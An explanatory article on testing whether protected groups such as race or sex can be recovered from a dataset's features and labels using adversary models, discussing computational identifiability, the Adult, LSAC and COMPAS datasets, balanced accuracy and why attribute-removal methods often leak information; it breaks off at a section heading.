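# Testing whether protected groups can be identified from a dataset's features and labels

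## What it means for a protected group to be identifiable from data

Models that help decide on loans, jobs or bail learn from tables of past cases. Organisations often leave race, sex and similar characteristics out of those tables, either because the law restricts their use or to keep the model from treating people differently based on them. The model can still do so if the remaining columns carry the same information. To test for this, researchers take a dataset that records the characteristic, hide that column, and train a model, called the adversary, to predict it from the others.

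Suppose a lender deletes race from its file on past borrowers but keeps other columns, including postcode, occupation and whether each borrower repaid. A protected attribute, written S, is a characteristic on which law or ethics restricts discrimination, in this case race. A protected group is the set of people who share one value of S. The repayment column is the label, Y, the outcome that the lender trains a model to predict. The other remaining columns are the features, X. If borrowers of different races tend to live in different places, postcode carries information about race and is therefore a proxy for it. Several columns can also be a proxy together, even when none is a proxy alone.

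*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loans, with no data on skin colour. The system learns that people from the postcode F-67075 tend to default. If that postcode is home mainly to one ethnic group, the bank treats that group worse even though it never recorded who belongs to it. Barocas and Selbst, whom the paper quotes, call this a redundant encoding, meaning that other columns happen to indicate who belongs to a protected group.

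*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists redundant encoding among discriminatory practices and describes it as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", the policy of ignoring race or sex. The paper argues that deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide homosexuality, and cites an informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the preferences of his male friends. It describes redlining, the denial of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of colour, as a well-known form of redundant encoding. It also notes that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect without anyone knowing it exists. A lender therefore cannot rule one out by examining its own intentions or reading the column names.

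Deleting the proxies as well can remove useful information. A postcode, for example, can carry information about both race and the local job market, and removing it loses both. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, warned that eliminating every feature correlated with a protected attribute might drastically reduce the usefulness of the data. This is a reason to measure how much the columns reveal about protected attributes before deciding what to do with them.

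### A definition relative to a class of functions

US rules generally bar creditors from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions mainly for testing compliance with fair-lending law. Motivated by situations like this, *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method intended to improve results for the worst-served group without using data on who belongs to it. The method rests on the hypothesis that membership in the hidden groups correlates with the features and the label. The paper makes this hypothesis precise using the notion of a computationally identifiable group.

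Let F be a class of functions, each of which takes one person's features x and label y and returns 0 or 1. Write G for the set of records that belong to members of the group. The group is computationally identifiable with respect to F if F contains a function f such that

$$f(x,y)=1 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad (x,y)\in G.$$

In the lender's case, f would be a rule that takes a borrower's postcode, occupation and repayment record and returns 1 for every member of the group and for nobody else.

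The label is included as an input because outcomes often differ between groups, so the label can help identify a person's group. In a widely used dataset of American law students, Le Quy and colleagues found that 92.1% of white students passed the bar exam, compared with 72.3% of the others. Knowing only that a student failed therefore raises the probability that the student is not white.

Whether a group is identifiable depends on the choice of F. Suppose the lender's file covers two postcodes, A and B, and two occupations, nurse and driver, with equal numbers of borrowers in each of the four combinations. The group consists of the nurses in A and the drivers in B. Neither column alone gives any information about membership, since half the borrowers in each postcode and half in each occupation belong to the group. The two columns together determine membership exactly, and a decision tree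 that splits first on postcode and then on occupation computes it without error. A linear model, which adds up a weight for each column and compares the sum with a threshold, can get at most three of the four combinations right, for an accuracy of 75%. The group is therefore computationally identifiable with respect to decision trees of depth two but not with respect to linear models.

If two borrowers have the same postcode, occupation and repayment record but different races, no function of those columns can tell them apart, so the group is not identifiable with respect to any F. If every row is unique and F contains all possible functions, every group is identifiable, because F includes a lookup table that lists each row and its group. Such a table would work equally well for groups assigned by coin toss, so the definition is nearly useless on any dataset with enough columns unless F is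 restricted.

### Where the restriction comes from

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) wanted to stop a predictor from neglecting parts of the population, not to recover hidden attributes. Their example is a mortgage lender and a community whose members are, on average, unlikely to repay. An algorithm that maximises the lender's returns might distinguish good risks from bad outside the community but give everyone inside it the same low score.

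Such a predictor can pass a standard check. A predictor is calibrated on a group if its stated probabilities match the true ones: among the members to whom it gives a 30% chance of repaying, the average chance really is about 30%. Giving every member of the community the community's average satisfies this perfectly, and it still harms the members who would have repaid. The remedy that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed, multicalibration, is to require calibration on many overlapping subpopulations at once, among them the qualified members of the community. With p<sub>i</sub> for the prediction about person i, p*<sub>i</sub> for that person's true probability and α for a small tolerance, the requirement is roughly that

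$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[p^*_i \mid i\in G,\ p_i=v\right]-v\,\right|\le\alpha$$

for every value v that the predictor uses and every subpopulation G in a chosen collection C.

If C contained every subpopulation, it would include each single borrower, and calibration on all of them would require knowing every individual's true probability. A lender never observes these probabilities, only whether each of a limited number of people repaid. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say the guarantee is out of reach from a small sample because it would essentially require perfect predictions.

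A second argument concerns hindsight. A forecaster gives a city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days a year ahead, and it rains on eight of them. The forecasts for the two dry days were far too high, but nothing known in advance distinguished those days from the other eight. Likewise, an auditor who waits for the outcomes can always assemble a set of borrowers who did better than predicted, but the set alone doesn't show whether the algorithm was careless or the borrowers were lucky. It is fair to blame the algorithm only for sets that someone could have picked out efficiently from the available data, hence the phrase "computationally identifiable". The 2017 paper gives simple examples of suitable classes, such as conjunctions of four attributes ("nurse, postcode A, under 30, no previous loan") or decision trees of bounded depth.

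The price of a larger class shows up in the sample size. If each subpopulation in C makes up at least a share γ of the whole, the algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues analyse needs a number of labelled examples on the order of

$$\frac{\log|C|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}.$$

The required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of groups in the class, so a class can contain many groups without requiring a very large sample. With 50 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 3.7 million conjunctions that specify the values of exactly four, and the natural logarithm of that number is only about 15. A population of 100,000 people has 2 to the power 100,000 subsets, and the logarithm of that number is about 69,000. Leaving out the small subsets hardly reduces this, since at least half of all subsets contain half the population or more. For a class this large, the sample has to grow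 in proportion to the population.

Lahoti and colleagues used the notion differently. In 2017, it protected every sufficiently large group that the class could pick out, whether or not anyone had a name for that group. In 2020, Lahoti and colleagues started with race and sex groups, as named in the law and the fairness literature, and assumed that the class could pick them out. They also added the label to the inputs. Their assumption may be false for a particular dataset, so it needs a test. They acknowledged that if it fails completely, and X and Y hold no signal about the protected groups, they could make no statement about improving a model for those groups.

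### Information, extraction and classification

A lender who asks whether race is identifiable from its data could be asking whether the data contains any information about race, whether a given kind of model can extract that information, or whether there is enough of it to classify individual borrowers. The answers can differ, and much confusion about test results comes from mixing up these questions.

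The columns hold no information about group membership if they are statistically independent of it. This means that, for every possible record, the probability that its owner belongs to the group equals the group's share of the whole file. *Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020), a study of credit data, describes how to replace features with transformed versions that are independent of the protected attribute, so that no model can infer the attribute from them. Independence has to hold for the columns jointly. In the example of the nurses and drivers, each column passes the check separately, but the two together fully reveal who belongs to the group.

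How much information about S an adversary can extract depends on the model and the amount of training data. Predicting S better than chance on unseen records shows that the information exists, but failure shows only that this kind of model, trained on this many records, did not find any. Lahoti and colleagues tested with a linear model, which would miss part or all of any pattern that depends on combinations of columns.

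Most datasets that contain proxies for a protected group do not contain enough information to classify individuals as members or non-members. Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers in each of two postcodes, and the protected group makes up 400 of them in the first and 200 in the second. Postcode is informative, because a borrower from the first is twice as likely to be a member. But most borrowers in both postcodes are not members, so the most accurate guess for every borrower is "not a member", as it would be without the postcode. If the lender stopped serving the first postcode, it would still turn away two thirds of the group and only 43% of everyone else. Dwork and colleagues list this practice separately from redlining in their catalogue, as a generalisation in which members of the group need not be a majority of those cut off.

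The same distinction arises in California, where state regulations on race-blind charging require the removal of explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, skin tone and personal names from the narratives that prosecutors read. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) measured how well a model could still predict whether the arrested person was non-White after a tool called bc2 redacted the narratives. Before redaction, the model classified 532 narratives confidently, with a predicted probability above 90% or below 10%. Redaction moved 360 of them (67.7%) into the range between. The new probabilities were close to those obtainable from background information such as the alleged offence, which already lets a prosecutor make a weakly informed guess, so some information about race remained.

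Measured against these distinctions, the formal definition is very strict. It requires one function that is right about everybody, and a model with 99% accuracy does not meet it. The test measures something looser. A graded version of the definition would ask for the smallest error that any function in the class makes,

$$\min_{f\in F}\ \Pr\left[f(x,y)\neq s\right],$$

where s is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others. Zero error is computational identifiability in the strict sense. The adversary is one function from F, found by training, so its accuracy on new records estimates a level that the class can reach and may well exceed. Lahoti and colleagues moved between the strict and the graded sense without remarking on it. They defined identifiability as all or nothing, reported the accuracy of a predictive model, and concluded that the groups in one of their datasets were "not as computationally-identifiable"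 as in the other two. About that dataset they added that they believed it did contain demographic signals, only not strong enough to predict the groups well. That is a claim about classification, and it leaves the existence of information untouched.

### Adult, LSAC and COMPAS

Lahoti and colleagues ran their test on three public datasets. All three record race and sex, so an experimenter can hide those columns from the adversary and then check its predictions against them. They formed the same protected groups in each dataset by combining race (White or Black) with sex (male or female). Other researchers more often divide race into white and non-white, as Le Quy and colleagues do for Adult and the law school data, and a score for one division doesn't apply to the other. The available versions of the datasets also differ in size.

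| Dataset | Records in Lahoti and colleagues | Records in Le Quy and colleagues, before cleaning | Columns in the latter besides race, sex and label | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 40,701 | 48,842 | 12 | Income above $50,000 a year |
| LSAC | 27,479 | 20,798 | 9 | Passed the bar exam |
| COMPAS | 7,215 | 7,214 | 49 | Re-arrested within two years |

The Adult dataset contains answers to the US Current Population Survey of March 1994. Barry Becker extracted the records, keeping people over 16 who had some income and worked at least some hours. The features listed on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) page include age, type of employer, education (as both a name and a number), marital status, occupation, capital gains and losses, weekly hours, native country, a survey weight, and a column called "relationship". Because the values of "relationship" include "Husband"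 and "Wife", that column strongly indicates the sex of many married people even after the sex column is removed.

Adult is the most popular dataset in fairness research. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness and found Adult in 118 of them, COMPAS in 81 and the law school data in 17. It considered the reasons for Adult's popularity weak, called the prediction task contrived, and noted that both accuracy and fairness results are very sensitive to the arbitrary $50,000 income threshold. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues) reconstructed a larger version from census sources and found idiosyncrasies in the original that limit how far its results carry over to other data. A high score for an adversary on Adult therefore describes only one filtered survey from the 1990s, and results may differ on other employment records.

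The LSAC data come from the Law School Admission Council, which followed the students who entered American law schools in autumn 1991. According to LSAC (1998), the study was mainly a response to rumours that so few examinees of colour passed the bar exam that potential applicants were questioning whether a legal education was worth the time and money. *A Forked River Runs Through Law* (2014) reports that the full study covers 27,478 students and records their grades, graduation status and bar results for up to five attempts. The smaller version that Le Quy and colleagues describe has nine features: undergraduate and law school grades, class rank in the first and third years, law school admission test score, family income bracket, full-time or part-time status, and the tier of the school. Neither this version nor Adult contains a postcode, the textbook proxy for race, so anything an adversary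 learns about race must come from other columns.

Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) is a risk assessment tool that the company Northpointe developed to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica assembled the dataset of the same name to audit the tool for racial bias. The dataset covers defendants whom the tool scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and it joins court, jail and prison records that ProPublica matched by name and date of birth. The features that researchers mostly use are age, the number of prior offences, counts of juvenile offences, and whether the current charge is a felony or a misdemeanour. Many of the other columns are dates, identifiers or the tool's own scores, and each research team decides which to keep.

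Fabris and colleagues point out that the dataset's label, often described as recidivism, records re-arrest. Re-arrest depends on where and how the police work as well as on who commits offences, and so do the counts of earlier offences among the features. An adversary that predicts race from these columns may therefore be detecting differences in policing as much as in conduct.

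## Setting up the test: records, inputs and adversary

The test's result depends on the choice of records, inputs and adversary. Lahoti and colleagues predicted race and sex in Adult, the law school data and COMPAS, giving their linear model both the features (X) and the labels (Y). They reported only accuracy, with one figure for each attribute in each dataset. The figures ranged from 0.58 to 0.94 and could have been quite different with other choices.

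### From records to a score

The experimenter first obtains records from the population of interest that state S for each person. If most records lack S, the experimenter has to use a smaller sample or a substitute. The values of S should come from a source other than the columns that the adversary will receive. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, studied Twitter messages whose race labels another team had inferred partly from the words in the messages. A model trained on those words predicted the labels with 83.9% accuracy. Some of that accuracy is circular, because the words had helped determine the labels. Elazar and Goldberg acknowledge that the data are an extreme case.

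The tester next decides which values of S to combine into one group and which records to drop. Lahoti and colleagues compared only white and Black people, while *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) combined the Black and Hispanic candidates in a dataset of firefighters' promotion exams into one non-white group. This choice can change how well a feature identifies the groups. If Black borrowers live in different districts from white borrowers but Hispanic borrowers live in the same districts as white borrowers, postcode separates Black from white much better than non-white from white.

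A numerical attribute such as age needs a cut-off. For a German credit dataset, Feldman and colleagues divided people at 25, because earlier researchers had found that this age allowed the most discrimination. That suits a worst-case check, but the result may not hold for other cut-offs. The experimenter should choose the cut-off before seeing any scores, because the highest score from ten cut-offs is partly luck.

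Combined groups such as Black women need their own test, because an adversary can predict race and sex accurately and still make most of its errors on Black women. Lahoti and colleagues wanted to improve results for such groups, but they predicted race and sex separately in their test. To check for this problem, the experimenter can train the adversary to predict the combined group. Feldman and colleagues handle attributes with several values by comparing each group in turn with a default group, usually the majority.

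The experimenter then removes S and any other protected columns from the inputs. Feldman and colleagues did this so that an adversary predicting sex, for example, could not use race. But if the lender's model will receive age, an adversary meant to show what that model could exploit should receive it too. Columns such as "relationship" in Adult stay in because they are the kind of proxy the test should detect. Feldman and colleagues, however, also dropped every categorical column without a natural order, because their method for altering data needs ordered values. This excluded occupation and "relationship" from Adult, so their results for that dataset probably understate how much the full table reveals about sex.

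Most adversaries need numerical inputs. Lahoti and colleagues turned each category into a set of yes-or-no columns, one per value, and rescaled all columns to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The experimenter then splits the records at random, trains the adversary on one part and scores it on the other. The experimenter should choose settings such as the learning rate using only the training part. The usual method is cross-validation, which means dividing the training records into, for example, five parts, training on four, checking on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been used once for checking.

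Lahoti and colleagues trained their models of income, bar passage and re-arrest on 70% of the records and tested them on the other 30%, with five-fold cross-validation. They don't state whether the test for race and sex used the same procedure. If they scored the adversary on its own training records, the figures could be too high, though a linear model can memorise little of a table with tens of thousands of rows.

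When one group is much larger than the other, an adversary can make few errors by always guessing the larger group. Feldman and colleagues therefore weighted the records so that both groups counted equally in training. They also chose settings by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates on the two groups. Balanced accuracy is one minus this rate, and guessing gives 0.5 for both. Lahoti and colleagues reported accuracy without adjusting for group size.

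The model in this test is separate from the reweighting network in Adversarially Reweighted Learning (ARL), the training method that Lahoti and colleagues proposed. The two are easy to confuse because both take X and Y as inputs, both were linear in these experiments, and their 2020 paper calls the reweighting network an "adversary". The reweighting network assigns a weight to each training record and is trained to give larger weights where the main model makes large errors. It never receives S, either as an input or as a prediction target.

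A high score on the test therefore shows that a linear model can recover S when trained on the true values, but not that the reweighting network found the groups. The network could put its extra weight on difficult cases scattered across all the groups.

### When to include the label

The adversary should use Y only if the experimenter wants to know what a system that receives Y could exploit. A lender's model scores a new applicant from X alone, because nobody yet knows whether the applicant will repay. A training method receives both X and Y, because it works on past cases whose outcomes the lender has recorded. Feldman and colleagues used X alone because they wanted to know what any classifier working from the features could do to a protected group.

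Lahoti and colleagues included the label Y because the reweighting network receives it, and their experiments suggest that this input matters. In one variant of ARL, they gave the network race and sex instead of X and Y. The main model's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner) was 0.879 for Black women in Adult. It rose to 0.907 when they added the label to the network's inputs. Without the label, the network had to give the same weight to high and low earners within a group.

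The two versions of the test can give very different results. Suppose the lender has 1,000 borrowers in group A, of whom 80% repaid, and 1,000 in group B, of whom 40% repaid. The only feature is the last digit of the account number, which has no connection with group or repayment. From X alone, no adversary can do better than guess, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50. Once the adversary has Y, it can assign everyone who repaid to A and everyone who defaulted to B. That is right for 800 members of A and 600 members of B, so balanced accuracy is

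$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.80+0.60)=0.70.$$

No adversary can do better on these data. The total variation distance between two groups is the largest difference between them in the probability of any one event. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, note that for a yes-or-no label this distance equals the difference between the groups' rates of positive labels, which here is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. With both groups counted equally, the best possible accuracy is (1 + 0.40) / 2, which is again 0.70.

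A score of 0.70 from X and Y together is thus possible even if the features reveal nothing about group membership. When an experimenter reports only the joint score, as Lahoti and colleagues did, readers can't tell how much of it comes from the label. Running the adversary on X alone, on Y alone and on both would separate the contributions. The joint score can also exceed the score from either input alone, because some features reveal group membership only in combination with the label.

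Leaving Y out of the inputs does not entirely remove its influence. If the features predict repayment well and the groups repay at different rates, an adversary can predict repayment from X and infer the group from that. Elazar and Goldberg met this problem when they built a collection of tweets in which men had written 80% of the positive messages and 20% of the negative ones. A model that recognised only a message's mood could have predicted the author's sex correctly most of the time. They therefore trained and tested their adversary on data with equal numbers of men and women for each mood.

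Zhao and colleagues use a separate adversary for each value of the label. The lender would train one on borrowers who repaid and another on borrowers who defaulted, to see whether the features reveal group membership among people with the same outcome. This is a narrower question than whether a deployed model could treat the groups differently, because such a model may well use features that reveal the group only through its repayment rate. A check on the deployed model should therefore let the adversary use the link between group and repayment rate too.

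A related test gives the adversary a trained model's predictions instead of the data. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) ran this test in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* to see whether someone who receives only a model's outputs can infer race or sex. If the model computes its outputs from X, they cannot contain more information about S than X does. A low score on one model's outputs shows little about the dataset, because another model trained on the same features may reveal more.

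### Choosing the adversary

A linear model trains quickly and its weights are easy to inspect, but it cannot fully capture a group like the nurses in postcode A and the drivers in postcode B.

That pattern is called "exclusive or", written xor, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It can also link a feature to the label. Let X be 1 for home owners and 0 for renters, and let Y be 1 for borrowers who repaid. Suppose the protected group consists of the owners who defaulted and the renters who repaid, so that S = X xor Y, with equal numbers of borrowers in all four rows:

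| X (owner) | Y (repaid) | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

To get every row right, a linear model with weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> and constant b would need a positive sum exactly where S is 1:

$$b<0,\qquad w_1+w_2+b<0,\qquad w_1+b>0,\qquad w_2+b>0.$$

The first two conditions add up to w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + 2b < 0, and the last two add up to w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + 2b > 0. These contradict each other, so no such model exists. Some linear rules get three of the four rows right, but standard training doesn't find those either. In each group, half own their homes and half repaid, so logistic regression, the usual linear method for yes-or-no outcomes, sets both weights to zero and predicts a probability of 0.5 for everyone. Its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as for columns of random digits.

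A decision tree of depth two again predicts S perfectly, but tree-fitting programs can have trouble finding it, because most choose each split by its immediate benefit, and here the first split has none. In real samples, small imbalances usually give the first split enough benefit for the program to continue. A linear model also predicts S perfectly if the experimenter adds the product of the two columns as a third input, since S = X + Y − 2XY. An adversary's power therefore depends on both the type of model and the form of the inputs.

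*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) includes a synthetic dataset with the same pattern. It has two features, and the sign of the second almost always reveals the group. The sign of the first is unrelated to the group, but its xor with the label gives the group almost without error. An experimenter who deleted the second feature and tested the first alone would find no sign of the group, although a training method with access to the label could still recover the group.

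Boosted trees can represent such combinations without the experimenter specifying them. A boosted model adds up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by those before it. XGBoost is a widely used implementation. Neural networks can also represent interactions, though they generally need more tuning.

A newer option is the tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on a very large number of tables, many of them synthetic. The user supplies records with known answers alongside those to predict, and the model returns predictions without further training. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) compared two recent ones, TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5, with older methods on 120 tasks built from US census data. The average AUC was about 0.80 for both, against 0.76 for XGBoost and 0.73 for logistic regression. The tasks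 were to predict labels such as income and employment, not S, and the older methods ran with default settings. The results are still a reason to include a foundation model among the adversaries, since predicting S from a table is the same kind of problem.

Feldman and colleagues observed that as algorithms get better at finding subtle patterns, they become better at both introducing bias and exposing it. In their words, "a better classifier provides a more sensitive detector". An adversary should therefore be at least as capable as the model being tested. If the lender plans to use boosted trees, a linear adversary can miss proxies that the lender's model will find.

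The linear adversary in the 2020 run is a fair guide to what the reweighting network could pick out, because Lahoti and colleagues found that a linear network worked best on their small datasets. It is a weak guide to what their main model could exploit, since that model was a neural network with two hidden layers and could use combinations of features that a linear adversary would miss.

An experimenter can start with logistic regression, then run boosted trees and a foundation model on the same split. A large gain over logistic regression suggests that much of the information is in interactions or curved relationships. If all three models score about the same, there is some evidence that the choice of model is not limiting the result, though the dataset may lack a useful column or have too few records to learn from.

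### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

A score clearly above chance on held-out records shows that the inputs contain information about S, but a score near chance applies only to the model, features and sample tried. Attempts to remove S from data provide the clearest evidence of this asymmetry.

Elazar and Goldberg trained a neural network to turn tweets into lists of numbers that would help predict a tweet's mood but not its author's race. During training, an adversary predicted race from the numbers, and the network learned to change the numbers so that the adversary would fail. By the end of training, the adversary was 49.0% accurate, on data where guessing gives 50%. They then froze the network and trained a fresh adversary with the same architecture on the same numbers. The fresh adversary was 56.0% accurate, and 59.7% accurate on a new set of tweets.

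The result held for other attributes and tasks. Fresh adversaries predicted race, sex and age with 56.0% to 63.1% accuracy, although the first adversary had finished at about 50% in every case. Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries sometimes reduced the leak but never eliminated it. The method did remove some of the information. Without the method, an adversary predicted race from the numbers with 64.5% accuracy in the first experiment.

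An adversary has a harder task in this experiment than in the ordinary test on a loan file, because the network kept changing the data to defeat it. But the fresh adversary did better than the first with the same architecture, so even a model of the right type can fail because of how its training went.

Changing the type of adversary can make a larger difference. Balunović and colleagues tested three earlier methods for hiding a protected attribute in Adult, which contains tabular data rather than text. For one method, an adversary of the type used in training scored 50.00%, so the attribute seemed to be completely hidden. The score rose to 85.18% when they applied a simple preprocessing step before training an adversary. For another method, a larger neural network raised the score from 72.05% to 84.58%.

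Balunović and colleagues therefore looked for a limit that applies to every possible adversary. If the experimenter knew how common each record was in each group, the best strategy would be to assign each record to the group in which it was more common. With groups of equal weight, its accuracy would be

$$\frac{1+\Delta}{2},$$

where Δ is the total variation distance between the groups' data. For most datasets nobody knows these frequencies exactly. A trained adversary gives only a lower estimate of Δ, because a better adversary might separate the groups further.

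Balunović and colleagues solved this by transforming the data with reversible functions, so that the frequencies after the transformation can be calculated from those before it. On Adult, this gave an upper limit of 61.12% for any adversary, and the adversary they trained reached 59.56%. The guarantee depends on an estimate of how the original data are distributed. If the estimates for the two groups are off by a combined total variation distance of ε, the true Δ can exceed the calculated one by ε, and they acknowledge that ε is often impractical to compute. The limit also applies only to the transformed data, not to what the original columns reveal.

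*FARE* (2022) avoids estimating a full distribution by restricting the transformation. Its main version uses a decision tree, which sorts records into a limited number of cells and discards the differences within each cell. Because there are few cells, one can count the members of each group in each cell and calculate how far those counts might be from the truth. This gives an upper limit on the unfairness of any later classifier, and the limit holds with high probability even though it is calculated from a finite sample. Trying more adversaries cannot establish such a limit, because it requires an argument about the whole distribution.

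Feldman and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they proposed using the test to certify that a dataset cannot lead to disparate impact, a large gap between groups in the rate of favourable decisions. Their argument assumes that the adversary has the lowest possible balanced error rate, but in practice they used logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a simple Bayesian classifier. A stronger model might have found information about S that all three missed.

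Recent tabular models make the gap between linear and other adversaries easy to see. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) tested correlation removal, which shifts every feature so that it no longer has a linear relationship with S. They then used a foundation model, TabPFN, to predict S from the shifted features. The table gives TabPFN's accuracy on four of their eight datasets.

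| Dataset | Original data | Training and test records altered | Only training records altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census: income | 77.2% | 100.0% | 53.8% |
| Census: public health insurance | 91.4% | 100.0% | 57.8% |
| Census: employment | 64.0% | 100.0% | 52.6% |
| German credit | 72.5% | 100.0% | 37.8% |

Removing the correlation made S perfectly predictable. Kenfack and colleagues explain that the size of each shift depends on S, so the shifts reveal it. Suppose two equally large groups work an average of 37.5 and 40 hours a week, and everyone reports whole hours. To equalise the averages, the method adds 1.25 hours to each value in the first group and subtracts 1.25 from each value in the second. All values in the first group then end in .25, and all those in the second end in .75. Logistic regression can't distinguish the groups because their averages are equal, but a flexible model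 can predict the group from the decimals.

The last column of the table shows a different kind of failure. When Kenfack and colleagues altered only the training records, accuracy on the income data fell to 53.8%, and they recommend this variant for reducing bias. But the test records were the originals, from which the same model had predicted S with 77.2% accuracy, so they still contained all the information. Accuracy fell because the adversary had learned from altered records and could not apply what it had learned to unaltered ones.

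As Elazar and Goldberg recommended, Kenfack and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adversary after trying to remove S. They used XGBoost, although their paper calls the adversaries "linear probes". On income data from Alabama, the average AUC for predicting sex, race and age was 0.783 from the original features and 0.542 from the version in which their method suppressed S most strongly, where chance is 0.5. The original features therefore contain information about these attributes. XGBoost could recover little of it after the strongest suppression, but another adversary might recover more.

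### Common faults

The 100% scores in those experiments came from leaked columns, meaning inputs that contain S in another form. Other examples are a code that combines race with sex, or a risk score calculated separately for each group. A useful check is whether the column would have the same values if nobody had recorded S. The shifted working hours fail this check, but "relationship" in Adult passes and is a genuine proxy, because the survey would have asked about it anyway. A near-perfect score is a reason to look for a leaked column before drawing conclusions about the population.

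Duplicates inflate scores when the same person appears in both the training and the test records. One of the collections that Elazar and Goldberg used had 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 messages each. If an experimenter split it message by message, most users would appear in both sets, and an adversary could predict a person's sex by matching their writing style to their training messages. Splitting by person avoids this, and also matters when a borrower has several loans. Two people with identical records are not duplicates in this sense, and both should stay.

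Balancing the groups can also introduce copies. If an experimenter repeats minority records and then splits the data, copies of the same record will end up in both the training and test sets. Splitting first and repeating records only in the training set avoids this. Lahoti and colleagues followed this order in a separate experiment on the effects of group size, over-sampling and under-sampling women in the training data while keeping the original test set fixed.

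Choosing settings by their scores on the test records also pushes the result up. Aalmoes and colleagues instead used the training records to choose the threshold at which their adversary assigned a person to a group. Adjusting this threshold helps when groups differ in size. The choice between adversaries should not depend on test scores either, because if an experimenter tries twenty and reports the best test score, part of that score is luck. To estimate how much, the experimenter can shuffle S at random among the records and repeat the whole procedure several times. Those runs show how high a score can get when there is nothing to find, but they will not reveal a leaked column, because shuffling breaks its link with S as well.

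The score is too imprecise to interpret if the test set has too few minority records. Aalmoes and colleagues started with 6,172 COMPAS records. They used most to train the model under attack and divided the rest between training and testing the adversary, which left 247 for the final score. About 19% of the people in the dataset are women, so those 247 records would include roughly 47 women. For an adversary that guesses at random, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points on accuracy for women and about 8 points on balanced accuracy, so a balanced accuracy of 0.56 on one such split could easily be chance.

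Luck also affects the choice between adversaries most when the test set is small. If twenty adversaries guessed independently at random on those 247 records, the best would typically reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.58. Aalmoes and colleagues reduced the uncertainty by repeating the splits and the training and averaging the results. The firefighters' dataset in Feldman and colleagues has only 118 people, with about 39 left for testing. Repeated splits help there too, but they cannot make up for having so few people in the data.

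## Scoring the adversary when the groups differ in size

Suppose the lender's test set contains 1,000 borrowers, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. A rule that assigns everyone to A has an accuracy of 0.90, which is the majority-class rate, or the larger group's share of the records. Now suppose an adversary correctly classifies 837 of the 900 members of A and 60 of the 100 members of B. Its accuracy is 0.897, slightly below that of the constant rule, even though its predictions are clearly related to group membership. Of the 123 borrowers it assigns to B, nearly half belong there, compared with a tenth of the whole test set.

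An accuracy figure therefore means little without the majority-class rate. Lahoti and colleagues used AUC rather than accuracy to measure how well their models predicted income, bar passage and re-arrest, because with AUC it is "not easy to receive high performance for trivial predictions". But they reported only accuracy for their test of whether race and sex are identifiable.

Trained models sometimes give everyone the same prediction. Le Quy and colleagues fitted logistic regression to the labels of fifteen datasets. The model that predicted whether Taiwanese credit card customers would default had an accuracy of 0.78, and the one that predicted whether diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days had an accuracy of 0.76. Both gave every person in the test set the same prediction. These models predicted labels, but an adversary can do the same when one group is much larger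 than the other.

### Balanced accuracy and the balanced error rate

Write r<sub>A</sub> for the share of A's members that the adversary assigns to A, and r<sub>B</sub> for the share of B's members that it assigns to B. Then

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{r_A+r_B}{2},\qquad \text{BER}=1-\text{balanced accuracy}.$$

For the adversary above, balanced accuracy is (0.93 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.765, and the balanced error rate (BER) is 0.235. The constant guess is correct for everyone in A and no one in B, so it scores 0.5 on both measures, whatever the group sizes.

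In *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) point out that BER equals the ordinary error rate when the two groups are the same size. For groups of different sizes, BER is therefore the error rate the adversary would have in a population with as many members of B as of A. They call S ε-predictable from X if some classifier in the chosen class has a BER of ε or less. This definition allows for degrees of identifiability and gives a small group as much weight as a large one.

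The average of the two rates doesn't show how well the adversary recognised each group. An adversary that recognised 93% of B and 60% of A would also score 0.765, but it would wrongly assign 360 members of A to B instead of 63. Experimenters should report both rates so that readers can calculate the other measures.

Balanced accuracy also does not reflect how rare the smaller group is. Suppose B makes up 100 of 10,000 borrowers, and an adversary correctly classifies 80% of each group. Its balanced accuracy is 0.80, which is strong evidence that the columns contain information about S. But it is unreliable for picking out individual members of B, because it assigns 80 members of B and 1,980 members of A to group B, so fewer than 4% of the borrowers it places in B belong there.

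### Why an adversary can ignore a small group

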